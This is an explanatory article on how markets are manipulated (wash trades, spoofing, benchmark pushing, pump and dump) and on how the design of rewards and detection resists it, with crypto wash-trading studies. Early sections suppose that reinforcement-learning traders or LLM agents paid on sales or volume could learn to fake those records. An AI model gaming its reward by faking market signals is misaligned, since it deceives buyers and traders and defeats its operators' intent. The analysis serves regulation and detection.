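# How autonomous trading agents can learn to fake market signals, and how market design resists it

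## Market signals, trading agents and the ways a signal can be faked

A market signal is a public record of market activity that others use to judge value, such as a share price, a day's trading volume, the number of units a shop has sold or a seller's rating. Market manipulation means acting to make such a signal misleading in order to gain from the error. *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Litov and Mei, 2004) studies US market corners dating back to 1863. In a corner, one party acquires nearly all the available supply of a stock or commodity and then dictates its price.

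Software now trades and sells on its owners' behalf, and some of it learns or plans. A reinforcement-learning trader is a program that learns by trial and error which actions raise a numerical reward, usually profit. An LLM agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose actions such as orders, listings or messages towards a goal. Both often try to raise a number that the market records. If a false record raises that number just as effectively as a true one, an agent could end up faking the record without anybody asking it to, though whether agents actually do this is an empirical question.

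### How an order book works

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order sets a price and stays in the book until it trades or the trader cancels it, while a market order trades immediately at the best price available.

*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The best bid, the highest price any buyer is offering, is $24.062, and the best offer, the lowest price any seller will take, is $24.069. A trader then sends a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. Only 1,700 shares are for sale at or below that price, so the order buys those at the prices their sellers posted. The order for the remaining 300 shares stays in the order book as the new best bid, at $24.08, and the best offer is now $24.09.

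One order has moved both quotes up by about two cents. The change in price that a trade or a displayed order causes is called price impact. The new quotes would be the same whether the buyer knew something about Microsoft or just had cash to invest.

Orders also carry information before they trade. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes that the price is more likely to rise when the book shows more buy volume than sell volume. Other traders can see this imbalance and act on it. But a trader can cancel a limit order any time before it trades, so some of the visible volume may come from orders that were never meant to trade.

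### Why people take records for value

A record of a sale is informative because somebody normally gave something up to produce it. In a trade at $24.08, the buyer wanted the share more than the money, and the seller wanted the reverse. A newcomer can use volume, the number of shares or contracts traded over a period, to judge how easy it will be to sell later. Similarly, a shop customer who cannot inspect the goods can use sales counts and ratings to see how many others bought them and whether they were pleased.

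All of this is indirect evidence, and traders who rely on it usually can't see who produced it. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) models this situation in the stock market. Its "information seekers" want to know what a stock is worth but have no access to facts about the company, so they try to infer from past prices, volumes and rumours whether somebody well informed is buying. They don't know who is buying and selling, so a trader who sells to himself can fool them.

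### How agents come to be paid in signals

The link between reward and signal is easiest to see in a reinforcement-learning trader. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) presents one that trades in a simulated market fed with real Nasdaq orders. Its reward is the percentage change in the total value of its portfolio since its last action. The portfolio gains value when its shares rise, and the reward is the same whether the agent predicted the rise or caused it.

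An LLM agent may have no formula of this kind. Its operator might just write "maximise sales" in its instructions and give it access to a shop. The operator assumes that the sales should go to people who want the goods, but leaves this out of the instructions. How far the model infers it depends on its training.

Some platforms pay rewards based on the record itself. Virtuals Protocol runs a blockchain platform where AI agents sell services to one another. It set aside up to $1 million a month for agents that sell through its system, according to SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, which is essentially promotional. An agent's owner could collect from such a scheme by opening a second account and buying from the first. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI* (2026)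 reported that the first round paid out half a million dollars on a little over $1 million of recorded revenue, and that some participants tried to manipulate it. The article did not specify whether these participants were people or their agents. The platform later planned to change its scoring to favour revenue from many different buyers, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026).

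Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. A sales count tracks value as long as the easiest way to raise it is to sell things that people want. Sellers have little reason to look for other ways until somebody pays for the count itself. Then every way of raising the count earns the same reward, including ways that involve no customer. A learning agent tries many actions and repeats those that earn rewards, so it has no reason to avoid faking sales unless its designer penalises or prevents it.

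### What is false in a false signal

A wash trade is a trade whose buyer and seller are the same party or act together, so the market records volume but no risk changes hands. Outside financial markets, the equivalent is a false transaction, a recorded sale or payment with no independent customer behind it. The party behind it often uses false identities, which are accounts it runs but presents as independent. *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (Kyle and Viswanathan, 2009) describes how such trades can make money. The manipulator buys an asset, pushing its price up, and then makes many fake transactions in it. A second trader sees a busy market, concludes that the asset will be easy to resell, and buys it from the manipulator. The fake trades then stop, and the second trader is left with an asset that few people want.

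Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to sell Microsoft shares might post large buy orders a little below the best bid. Other traders see the imbalance and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them and then cancels the buy orders, so the record contains no false trades.

A trader can fake **the price** itself by making real trades, at real risk, in order to move it. The usual target is a benchmark, a published price or rate that is computed from market activity and used to settle other contracts. Verstein's *Benchmark Manipulation* points out that industrial contracts, financial derivatives and even statutes refer to benchmarks such as LIBOR (for decades a standard interest rate for loans between banks) or the S&P 500 share index. One common form of this manipulation is "banging the close". Better Regulation's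 *Banging the Close* (2011) defines it as buying or selling many futures contracts in the closing minutes that fix the day's settlement price, in order to benefit an even larger position that pays out according to that price. The trader may well lose money on the futures. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) treats such deliberately uneconomic trading as putting false information into the market, since other traders assume that people who buy at a high price believe the thing is worth it.

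In a pump and dump, the false signal is information about an asset. A party buys the asset, promotes it misleadingly and sells to those who respond. The trades and orders are genuine, but the promotion raises the price, and the higher price misleads people who never read the promotion.

An older and more widely used division, from Allen and Gale's *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992), sorts manipulation by its method. *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation* (2013) summarises it. Action-based manipulation changes the actual or perceived value of the asset, as when a company's president sells its shares short (a bet that they will fall) and then closes its mills. Information-based manipulation uses false information or rumours. Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. Allen and Gale showed that even a trader who knows nothing can profit from trade-based manipulation,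 provided that other investors think the trader might know something. This is surprising because the trader's own buying raises the price they pay, and their selling lowers the price they receive.

Wash trades are hard to classify in this scheme. They are trades, but they work by creating a false impression, and Aggarwal and Wu group them with rumours. Their classification affects claims about which kind of manipulation is more common. *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation* says trade-based manipulation is more common, while Aggarwal and Wu report that rumours and wash trades make up most of the cases they observe. These statements conflict only if wash trades do not count as trade-based. Sorting manipulation by what is false about the signal avoids this problem and also suggests what a market's operator would have to check: who is behind an account, cancelled orders,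 trading near the time a benchmark is fixed, or what sellers have told buyers.

For markets in which contracts pay out on real-world events, such as an election result, *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) distinguishes between pushing the contract's price, changing the event itself, and corrupting the procedure that decides what happened and who gets paid. It separates all three from informed trading, in which a trader uses knowledge that the public price does not yet reflect but leaves the event and the procedure alone. Informed trading may be illegal, depending on where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't make the signal false and usually makes it more accurate.

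### Hard cases

Whether something produces a record without adding value is a poor test for identifying these schemes, even though that may seem to be what they have in common.

A market maker posts bids and offers all day and profits from the gap between them. If she buys 10,000 shares and sells 10,000 shares, she is not wash trading, even though she adds to the day's volume and ends with the same position she started with. The definition of wash trading in the *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, requires that the trades take place "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". Each of her trades changed her position, and she bore the risk until the next one. Each was also with someone else who wanted to trade at that moment and could because she was there.

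An accidental self-match is harder. A self-match is a trade in which an account's new order meets its own standing order, with or without intent. Suppose a firm runs two trading programs through one account, and one program's buy order happens to meet the other's sell order. Mechanically this is a wash trade. What is missing is the purpose: the CFTC's definition speaks of trades made to give an appearance, and Futures Fundamentals' *Preventing Market Abuse* of trades made intentionally. Someone reading the volume figure is misled by exactly the same amount either way. (A broker who matches two customers is doing something else. A speaker from the SEC, the US securities regulator, defended this in 1939 on the ground that a real customer stands on each side.)

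A large honest order can also distort a price. The Microsoft buyer above moved the price and may have had no information at all, so the price might now be slightly wrong. In August 2004, Citigroup sold more than 200 different Eurozone government bonds within two minutes, waited for prices to fall and bought some of them back. Aggarwal and Wu put the sales at €11 billion and the repurchases at €4 billion, and explain that the trading system's rules obliged dealers to keep quoting prices throughout. Allen and colleagues estimate that the bank gained about €15 million and add that the market was much less liquid afterwards. Citigroup profited from the fall in price, which an honest seller accepts as a cost. Buying back soon after selling can suggest manipulation but hardly proves it, because honest traders also change their minds.

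Finally, a firm may buy its own product to check that the checkout and delivery work. The test is useful, but it also records a sale with no independent customer behind it. If the shop ranks products by sales, the firm's product moves up, which the firm can fix by leaving test purchases out of the count. A gambler who buys shares on a whim adds almost no value, but his trade is not fake. To judge whether a signal is fake, it is therefore better to ask what others will infer from the record, whether that inference is wrong, and whether somebody set out to gain from the error than to ask whether the trade was useful.

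### Kyle and Viswanathan's test

Kyle and Viswanathan (2008) make a more exact proposal for prices. They suggest that a trading strategy should not count as illegal price manipulation unless the trader intends a scheme that both makes prices less accurate as signals for allocating resources and makes markets less liquid, meaning that others must pay more to trade away their risks.

A scheme must harm both accuracy and liquidity to be "unambiguously bad", because ordinary trading often harms one of them. Kyle and Viswanathan explain in their slides that informed traders make prices more accurate but the market less liquid, because anyone who trades with them is likely to lose. People who trade for other reasons, such as a farmer insuring against a fall in the wheat price, may make prices less accurate but the market more liquid. A rule against harming accuracy would therefore catch the farmer,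 and a rule against harming liquidity would catch an analyst who did good research.

Fake transactions count as manipulation under Kyle and Viswanathan's test because they distort the price and also leave traders unable to trust public data on the market's liquidity. A pump and dump based on false statements also counts. By the same reasoning, spoofing should too, although the slides do not discuss it. The market maker and the large honest order do not count, and neither does some deception, such as when an informed buyer mixes in a few sales to disguise what he is doing. Kyle and Viswanathan consider this merely bluffing, and they reject the idea that manipulation is simply deceit or influencing what others believe.

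The test applies only to prices. A sales count or a star rating has no liquidity to harm, so those have to be judged by the looser questions above. The test also depends on intent, which is difficult to establish even for people. In Kyle and Viswanathan's example, a chief executive talks up the company without saying anything provably untrue. He may be running a pump and dump, or he may just be an optimist. The law also has to work out what intent could mean for a program.

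Kyle and Viswanathan's most disputed verdict concerns the close of trading. A trader who holds contracts that are about to expire and pay out in cash may buy replacements in the closing minutes to keep the same exposure. Kyle and Viswanathan call this "punching the close" and consider it benign, though they note that British and EU regulators seem to dislike it. It differs from banging the close, in which she buys to raise the payout on her expiring contracts. If she holds 100 expiring contracts and buys 100 replacements, each cent she adds to the price earns her 100 cents on the old contracts and costs her up to 100 on the new ones, so she has nothing to gain from pushing it up. If she holds 1,000 expiring contracts and buys 100, each cent earns her 1,000 and costs her at most 100. The exchange receives identical orders in both cases, so only someone who can see her other positions can tell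 them apart.

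## When faking a signal pays

Faking a signal pays when the reward for it exceeds the cost of faking it. An agent that buys its own item may pay only a platform fee, while one that pushes up a share price must buy real shares at rising prices.

### A bonus for each sale

Suppose an agent sells a service for $1 on a platform that keeps 5% of every payment. Providing the service costs 60 cents, so each sale earns the agent 35 cents. The agent's owner then adds a 20-cent bonus for every recorded sale. An honest sale now earns 55 cents, and with 100 customers the agent earns $55.

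The agent can also buy from itself through a second account. It gets its dollar back minus the 5-cent fee, without providing any service. After the bonus, each self-purchase earns 15 cents. An honest sale earns more than three times as much, but the agent has a limited number of customers and can buy from itself as often as it likes. A thousand self-purchases earn $150. They need very little capital, because the agent can reuse the same dollar and the fees total $50.

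Self-purchases pay when the bonus exceeds the sum of the fee, whatever the agent must spend to make the sale look real, and the expected penalty. If the platform checks that somebody actually performed the service, each self-purchase costs the agent another 60 cents, so it loses 45 cents. If the platform instead catches one self-purchase in a hundred and fines the agent $15, the expected penalty is 15 cents, which cancels the gain.

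Without the bonus, each self-purchase loses 5 cents. Self-purchases might still pay if a higher sales count attracts real customers, but the agent would need 143 extra customers at 35 cents each to recover the $50 in fees. That return is much less certain than a bonus. It also arrives later, which probably makes it harder for a program to discover by trial and error.

### A reward pool shared by volume

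Some platforms set aside a fixed sum and divide it among traders in proportion to their volume. Traders have gamed real schemes of this kind, but the incentive is easier to see in an invented one. Call the pool R, the honest volume H and the fee per dollar traded f. A trader who adds x dollars of fake volume receives the fraction x/(H + x) of the pool, so her profit is

Rx/(H + x) − fx

The first fake dollar earns about R/H, where R is the pool and H is honest volume, and it costs the fee, f. Faking therefore pays when R/H is greater than f plus the expected penalty per fake dollar. With a pool of $100,000, honest volume of $5 million and a 1% fee, the first fake dollar earns about 2 cents and costs 1 cent before any penalty.

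Each further dollar earns less, because the pool is fixed and the total volume keeps growing. Ignoring penalties, she should stop when the next dollar earns exactly the fee, that is, when RH/(H + x)² = f. Solving for x gives

x = √(RH/f) − H

which is about $2.07 million here. She collects $29,289 from the pool, pays $20,711 in fees and keeps about $8,580. The honest traders receive $70,711 instead of $100,000, and the market's recorded volume is 41% too high.

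Faking pays less when there is more honest volume. With $10 million of honest volume, the first fake dollar would earn 1 cent and cost 1 cent, so there would be nothing to gain. With only $50,000, as a new market might have, the same formula gives about $657,000 of fake volume, or 13 fake dollars for every honest one. Platforms often use rewards to get a new market going, which is when the rewards are easiest to exploit.

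A trader with a lot of honest volume has less reason to fake, because her fake volume lowers the reward on her honest volume. If her honest volume is h, the first fake dollar earns her R(H − h)/H². In the $5 million market, a trader with half of the honest volume would only break even.

Now suppose there is no honest volume and n identical traders fake. Each picks the volume that is best for her given what the others do. Their total fake volume is then R(n − 1)/(nf), and each earns R/n². Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how much people spend competing for political favours. With the same pool and fee:

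| Number of fakers | Total fake volume | Total fees | Profit of each faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $8 million | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $9.9 million | $99,000 | $10 |

A lone faker would need only a tiny trade to collect the whole pool. As more fakers join, they spend nearly all of the pool on fees. If the platform collects those fees, it gets most of its money back and can report almost $10 million of volume with no real customers.

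### Buying shares and selling them back

A trader who pushes up a share price has to make her profit by trading the shares. Suppose a share trades at $10, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by a cent and every 100 sold lower it by a cent. If she buys 10,000 shares in small orders, the price climbs to $11 and she pays $10.50 per share on average. When she sells them the same way, the price falls back to $10 and she receives $10.50 on average. She has earned nothing, and she still has to pay any trading fees and the gap between the bid and the offer. Aggarwal and Wu call this the unraveling problem.

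The same thing happens with a trade of any size. Let λ be the amount each share traded moves the price, here $0.0001. Buying q shares costs an average of λq/2 per share above the starting price, and selling them brings in the same average amount per share above it.

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl work out the general conditions under which such a round trip can pay. They define price manipulation as buying and selling the same total number of shares, over a series of trades, with a positive expected profit. The trader in their model has no special knowledge of the share, but has carefully estimated how trades move its price. They separate a trade's permanent effect on the price from its temporary effect, which disappears by the next trade. If these effects stay the same over time, manipulation is impossible only if the permanent effect is proportional to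 the size of the trade and equally large for purchases and sales. The temporary effect can depend on trade size in more complicated ways.

To see why price changes must be proportional to order size, suppose a 100-share order moves the price by 1 cent but a 1,000-share order moves it by only 5 cents. A trader can buy 10,000 shares in a hundred small orders, pushing the price from $10 to $11. She then sells them in ten large orders, which lower the price to $10.50, and makes about $2,200.

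She can also profit if purchases move the price more than sales do. Suppose each 100 shares bought still add a cent, but each 100 sold take off only half a cent. She buys at $10.50 on average, as before. Her sales lower the price from $11 to $10.50, so she receives $10.75 on average and earns $2,500. If a purchased share raises the price by λ₁ and a sold share lowers it by λ₂, her profit before trading costs is

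q²(λ₁ − λ₂)/2

Doubling the number of shares quadruples this profit, while fees and the cost of the bid–offer gap only double. A big enough round trip, split into enough small orders, would therefore cover these costs. Huberman and Stanzl's model assumes that someone is always willing to trade and always responds the same way. In a real market, dealers who lost money like this would probably change how they respond.

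Even when price effects are equal and proportional, a trader can profit from moving the price if those effects change over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example where each share traded moves the price by $1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. Starting from $10, a trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12 and earns $1. If she buys q shares in each of the first two periods and sells them all in the third, she earns q² dollars. She profits by buying while the market is thin and selling once it is more liquid.

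Huberman and Stanzl cite several studies that found that large purchases move prices more than large sales, and others that found the opposite. Either finding, taken literally, would mean that easy profits are available. But Huberman and Stanzl suggest that the studies may be wrong to treat price impact as constant over time.

There are economic reasons, though, to expect purchases and sales to affect prices differently. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, point out that people who buy for ordinary reasons can usually choose when to buy, while people who need cash may have to sell at once. Ordinary buyers therefore gather at times when they are less likely to trade against someone better informed. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price more, which a manipulator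 can exploit.

A round trip may also pay because it makes other people trade. *Optimal attacks* considers markets where some participants must trade when prices move in a certain way. Even if Huberman and Stanzl's condition holds, a trader can push the price far enough to trigger these forced trades and profit from them. Traders who chase rising prices can have a similar effect.

### Contracts that settle at the pushed price

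A trader who holds a contract tied to the price doesn't need any asymmetry to profit from moving it. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, study futures contracts that pay the holder according to the market price at the end, with no goods delivered. They show that a trader with no information can profit on average by taking a futures position and then trading in the underlying market to move that price.

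A stripped-down version shows how. Suppose the trader has a contract on B shares, so that she gains B dollars for every dollar added to the settlement price. Just before settlement she buys q shares, which raises the price by λq and earns her λqB on the contract. Assume the worst for the shares themselves: right after settlement the price drops back to where it started, and she has to sell them all there. She paid λq/2 too much for each, so she loses λq²/2. Her net gain is

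λqB − λq²/2

Her profit is largest when she buys as many shares as the contract covers (q = B), and is then λB²/2. With the $10 share from before and a contract on 10,000 shares, her best choice is to buy 10,000 shares. She gains $10,000 on the contract and loses $5,000 on the shares, for a profit of $5,000. If she bought only 5,000 shares, her profit would be $3,750, and if she bought 20,000, the loss on the shares would cancel the gain on the contract.

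Making the market ten times as liquid cuts λ, and therefore her gain, to a tenth, but her gain rises a hundredfold if her contract becomes ten times as large. A benchmark computed from a liquid market can therefore still be worth manipulating if the contracts that depend on it are large enough.

She also needs someone to take the other side of the contract. If they knew she was going to push the price up by a dollar, they would charge her a dollar more per share. So she needs them to mistake her for an ordinary customer, such as one insuring against a price change.

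*Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (Yadlin, 2001) describes a real agreement with this structure. Gulf & Western agreed to buy back a block of its shares from the financier Ivan Boesky at the next day's closing price. Boesky asked another trader, John Mulheren, to bid the price up. By Yadlin's account, Mulheren's bids earned Boesky an extra $850,000. Boesky was convicted of securities fraud, while Mulheren was acquitted on appeal.

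Competition between manipulators reduces their profits but doesn't remove the harm. Kumar and Seppi find that profits fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows, but manipulation still affects the market's liquidity. Zhang (2019), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, finds that everyone can end up worse off, including the manipulators. Each manipulator has a reason to push the price whatever the others do, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

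### Uninformed buying that may be informed

In Allen and Gale's model, the uninformed trader profits without any linked contract, even though everyone is rational. A large trader buys shares either because he knows they are undervalued (perhaps a takeover is coming) or because he plans to manipulate the price. Other investors see the same purchase in both cases, so they can only assign a probability to each.

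Suppose a share is worth $14 if there will be a takeover and $10 if there won't. The large trader pays an average of $11 a share to holders who are happy to sell a little above the going price. Other investors notice the buying. From experience, they believe that three out of four such buyers know about a takeover, so they value the share at $13. If the trader can sell to them at that price, he makes $2 a share, whether or not he knew about a takeover.

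The investors are reasonable to follow large buyers. They gain $1 three times out of four and lose $3 one time in four, so they break even on average. If they refused to follow, they would also miss the real takeovers.

The investors pay $10 plus $4 times their estimate of the probability that the buyer is informed, so the manipulator profits whenever that estimate is above 25%. Manipulation becomes unprofitable when too few of the buyers who look informed really are. If manipulators became so common that only one large buyer in five was informed, the investors would value the share at just $10.80, and the manipulator would lose 20 cents on each one.

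The trader's sales must not give him away either. If informed traders always waited for the takeover news, anyone who sold beforehand would reveal that he knew nothing. The fake therefore works only if informed traders sometimes sell early too, or if sales are anonymous.

Aggarwal and Wu extend the model by adding the information seekers described earlier. More information seekers usually make the market more accurate, but they also compete for shares. When a manipulator is present, this competition raises the price at which he can sell and makes manipulation more attractive. Aggarwal and Wu find that adding information seekers can make the market less efficient overall.

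Informed traders may also have a reason to mislead. Chakraborty and Yılmaz study a market where traders can't be sure that anyone else is informed. They prove that if there are enough rounds of trading before the private information becomes public, the informed trader manipulates the market in every equilibrium. He sometimes trades against what he knows, accepting a loss now so that he can trade at better prices later.

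### Why manipulation may defeat itself

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that the law shouldn't prohibit manipulation through real trades, partly because such manipulation is self-deterring. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) set out Fischel and Ross's two arguments and reply to both.

Fischel and Ross first argue that trades in large companies' shares barely move the price. Holders can sell and buy something similar instead, so a buyer doesn't need to offer much more to get the shares. Fox and colleagues respond that dealers in an anonymous market can't tell who is trading. Any order might come from someone with information the dealers lack, so they adjust their prices at least a little after each one.

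Fischel and Ross then argue that a manipulator can't profit even if her trades move the price. If the market thinks she is informed when she buys, it will also think so when she sells, and the price will go back down. She buys at the offer and sells at the bid, so she loses money on average. This is the zero-profit round trip from above with trading costs included. The argument is correct if purchases and sales move the price by equal amounts and the trader has no other interest in the price.

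Fox and colleagues accept the logic but think that traders can sometimes predict when the effects will be unequal. They give three examples:

- Before a company announces its earnings, dealers worry more about insiders and react more strongly to orders. A manipulator can buy before the announcement and sell after it.
- Some traders leave standing instructions to buy if the price rises above a certain level, in order to limit their losses on a bet that it will fall. A manipulator's purchases can set off these instructions and push the price up further, while her later sales may not set off anything similar on the way down.
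- The order book may have few offers to sell near the current price and many bids. Purchases then move the price quickly, and sales move it slowly.

All of these strategies carry risks or costs. Before an earnings announcement, a real insider may well be trading in the opposite direction, and the manipulator could be left with a large holding when bad news comes out. Many exchanges don't show the standing instructions or all of the orders in the book, so she would have to place test orders to find them, which can be expensive.

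Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases that the SEC brought from 1990 to 2001 and found that prices were higher when manipulators sold than when they bought. They concluded that the unraveling problem does not apply in practice. But most of these cases involved rumours or wash trades, while Fischel and Ross were discussing only real trades. The SEC also had to notice a scheme before it could bring a case, and it may be less likely to notice one that failed to move the price. The data therefore show that manipulation can work, but give little evidence of how often real trades alone are enough.

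Fischel and Ross's argument seems most convincing for a trader in a busy market who has no outside interest in the price. It doesn't apply to a trader who holds a linked contract. As Fox and colleagues note, she only needs the gain on the contract to exceed her trading costs, which is easy unless the contract is small. The argument also doesn't apply to sales bonuses and reward pools, where the faker never has to sell anything back at a worse price.

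### When a manipulator makes prices more accurate

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that a manipulator's presence can make a prediction market's forecast better. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and others use the price as a forecast. Critics worry that someone who wants to influence a policy could mislead those others by trading to move the price.

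Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader who researches it carefully would estimate the probability at 60%. A manipulator buys until the price is 70 cents. Anyone who has done the research can sell to him at 70 and expect to earn 10 cents per contract. Without the manipulator, they might have earned only a cent or two per contract, and nobody would have bothered with the research. If traders expect manipulators to turn up, more of them will do the research, and the price becomes more accurate on average.

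In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has a target price and dislikes deviations from it in proportion to their square. The other traders don't know the target, but if they expect him to push the price up by 10 cents on average, they allow for it, so his average target has no effect on the price. Their uncertainty about his target still affects the price, and more of it can make the price more accurate by raising the profit from being informed.

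This is a claim about averages. In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed, a manipulator who buys more does raise the price. The benefit comes from how other traders behave when they know manipulators may be present.

The model depends on strong assumptions, listed in a passage from the paper quoted on Overcoming Bias. They include traders who don't mind risk, no trading costs, unlimited budgets, and a single manipulator whose strength of desire to manipulate is common knowledge. The budget assumption looks especially important because informed traders with little money can't keep selling to a manipulator who has a lot, even if they are sure he is wrong.

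Experiments give mixed results. Hanson cites laboratory markets in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), also in the laboratory, found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading forecasters could destroy a prediction market's accuracy. *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a field experiment in which the effects of trades in real prediction markets were still visible 60 days later, although they had partly faded. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to manipulate. These results fit Hanson and Oprea's mechanism fairly well, since it needs informed traders who can respond, but the lasting effects suggest that the response can be slow.

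Fox and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about share prices. They argue that manipulation leads dealers to widen the gap between their bids and offers, which makes research less profitable and prices less accurate. The disagreement comes largely from whether the manipulator loses money. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator is willing to lose on his trades to influence the price, so he effectively pays other people to do research. Fox and colleagues' manipulator profits from his trades, and the dealers have to recover their losses from everyone else.

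Hanson and Oprea's mechanism also works only if people can bet against the false signal. A trader who knows a contract is overpriced can sell it. A customer who suspects 900 of a shop's 1,000 recorded sales are fake can buy elsewhere, but she earns nothing by investigating or telling anyone.

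## Faked volume and false sales in human markets

Academics and prosecutors have done much of the investigating, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. Most of their evidence comes from cryptocurrency markets, where one person can often open any number of accounts without giving a name. As far as anyone knows, people devised all the schemes, though they often used simple programs to place the trades.

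### Exchanges that inflate their own volume

Most cryptocurrency trading takes place on exchanges that publish the size, price and time of each trade but not who made it, so nobody outside the exchange can show that a particular trade was fake. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether the trades on an exchange, taken together, look genuine. They examined about 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. They used the three exchanges that held a New York State licence as the benchmark for honest trading and classed the other 26 as unregulated.

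The first test uses the first digit of each trade's size. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number starts with the digit N is log₁₀(1 + 1/N), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow or shrink by percentages. If a trader's orders grow by 10% each time, she needs about seven steps to get from 1 bitcoin to 2, but only about one to get from 9 to 10, so many more of her orders start with a 1. A program that picks sizes evenly between 1 and 10 bitcoins would produce about as many sizes that start with 9 as with 1.

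The second test measures how often trade sizes are round numbers, which people favor and programs have no reason to. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin. The most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%.

In their third test, Cong and colleagues checked whether each exchange's largest trades followed a pattern found in ordinary financial markets. In those markets, the share of trades bigger than some size x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, so doubling x leaves between a quarter and a half as many trades above it.

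The licensed exchanges passed every test. The ten unregulated exchanges with the most web traffic failed about 21% of their tests on average, and the other sixteen failed about 62%.

Cong and colleagues also used round sizes to estimate how much volume was fake. They calculated how much unrounded volume normally accompanies each dollar of round volume on the licensed exchanges, and treated any excess on the unregulated exchanges as wash trading. Suppose the normal ratio is $7 of unrounded volume to $3 of round volume, and an unregulated exchange reports $94 million unrounded and $6 million round. At the normal ratio, $6 million of round volume would accompany $14 million of unrounded volume, so the other $80 million counts as fake. By this method, they estimated that 77.5% of the volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake.

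This figure depends heavily on the method. When Cong and colleagues estimated the fake share from first digits instead, they got 16.3%. They regard this as a lower bound, because it misses fake trades whose first digits follow the expected pattern. The higher figure assumes that honest trading programs are equally common on licensed and unregulated exchanges. If they are more common on the unregulated ones, some of their trades will be wrongly counted as fake. Binance, Huobi and Okex, for example, failed only one or two of the pattern tests, yet the method classifies more than half of their volume, on average, as wash trading. The benchmark also consists of just three licensed exchanges, although the method worked when tested on them. Using any two to judge the third, Cong and colleagues found less than 5% of the volume to be fake.

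An exchange can gain customers by reporting more volume. CoinMarketCap, a website that many traders use to choose an exchange, then ranked exchanges almost entirely by reported volume, and 17 of the unregulated exchanges got more than 30% of their web traffic through it. Cong and colleagues calculate that an exchange that faked 70% of its volume moved up 46 places, according to their introduction, or more than 25, according to their later analysis. Unregulated exchanges up to five years old, which had the most to gain from being noticed, faked an estimated 83% of their volume, compared with 48% for older ones. After Cong and colleagues circulated their results, several ranking sites stopped relying on volume alone.

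Customers can wash trade too, but Cong and colleagues mainly suspect the exchanges. If customers were mainly responsible, higher trading fees should discourage fake volume, but the study found no systematic relation between the two. The Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades on its platform, worth around 590,000 bitcoins, in a 2020 settlement with the Ontario Securities Commission.

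### Checking the tests against known wash trades

Confessions like Coinsquare's are rare, and so are records that prove which trades were fake. Hackers leaked one such set of records in 2014, when Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed. The records include the buyer's and seller's account numbers for each trade. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, found more than 115,000 trades in which the two numbers were the same. These made up over 2% of trades between June 2011 and May 2013. The true share of fake trades was probably higher, because one person could register several accounts and trade between them.

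Aloosh and Li then used these trades to check the statistical tests. The tests based on first digits and round trade sizes helped reveal wash trading, although the second needed a careful definition of "round". The test based on the largest trades gave a result in the opposite direction from the one expected, which casts doubt on one of Cong and colleagues' three tests.

The estimates of how much volume is fake did worse. Hemenway Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang (2023), in *Can AI Detect Wash Trading?*, report that Aloosh and Li's direct methods attribute about 34% of the value traded on Mt. Gox to wash trading, while the round-size method finds only about 3%. So the round-size method's estimates can be much too low as well as too high. It can miss wash traders who type in round numbers, because they look like honest customers. Mt. Gox was also an early exchange with few competitors, as Aloosh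 and Li point out, so its wash traders may have behaved differently from later ones.

### Following trades from account to account

Some exchanges run as programs on a public blockchain, which records the accounts on both sides of every trade. Victor and Weintraud (*Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, 2021) used these records to study trading on two such exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, from 2017 to 2020. They drew a graph for each token (a tradable asset on a blockchain), with a point for every account and an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. If A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C and C sells them back to A, the arrows form a loop. The market records 300 tokens of volume, but each account ends with what it held at the start.

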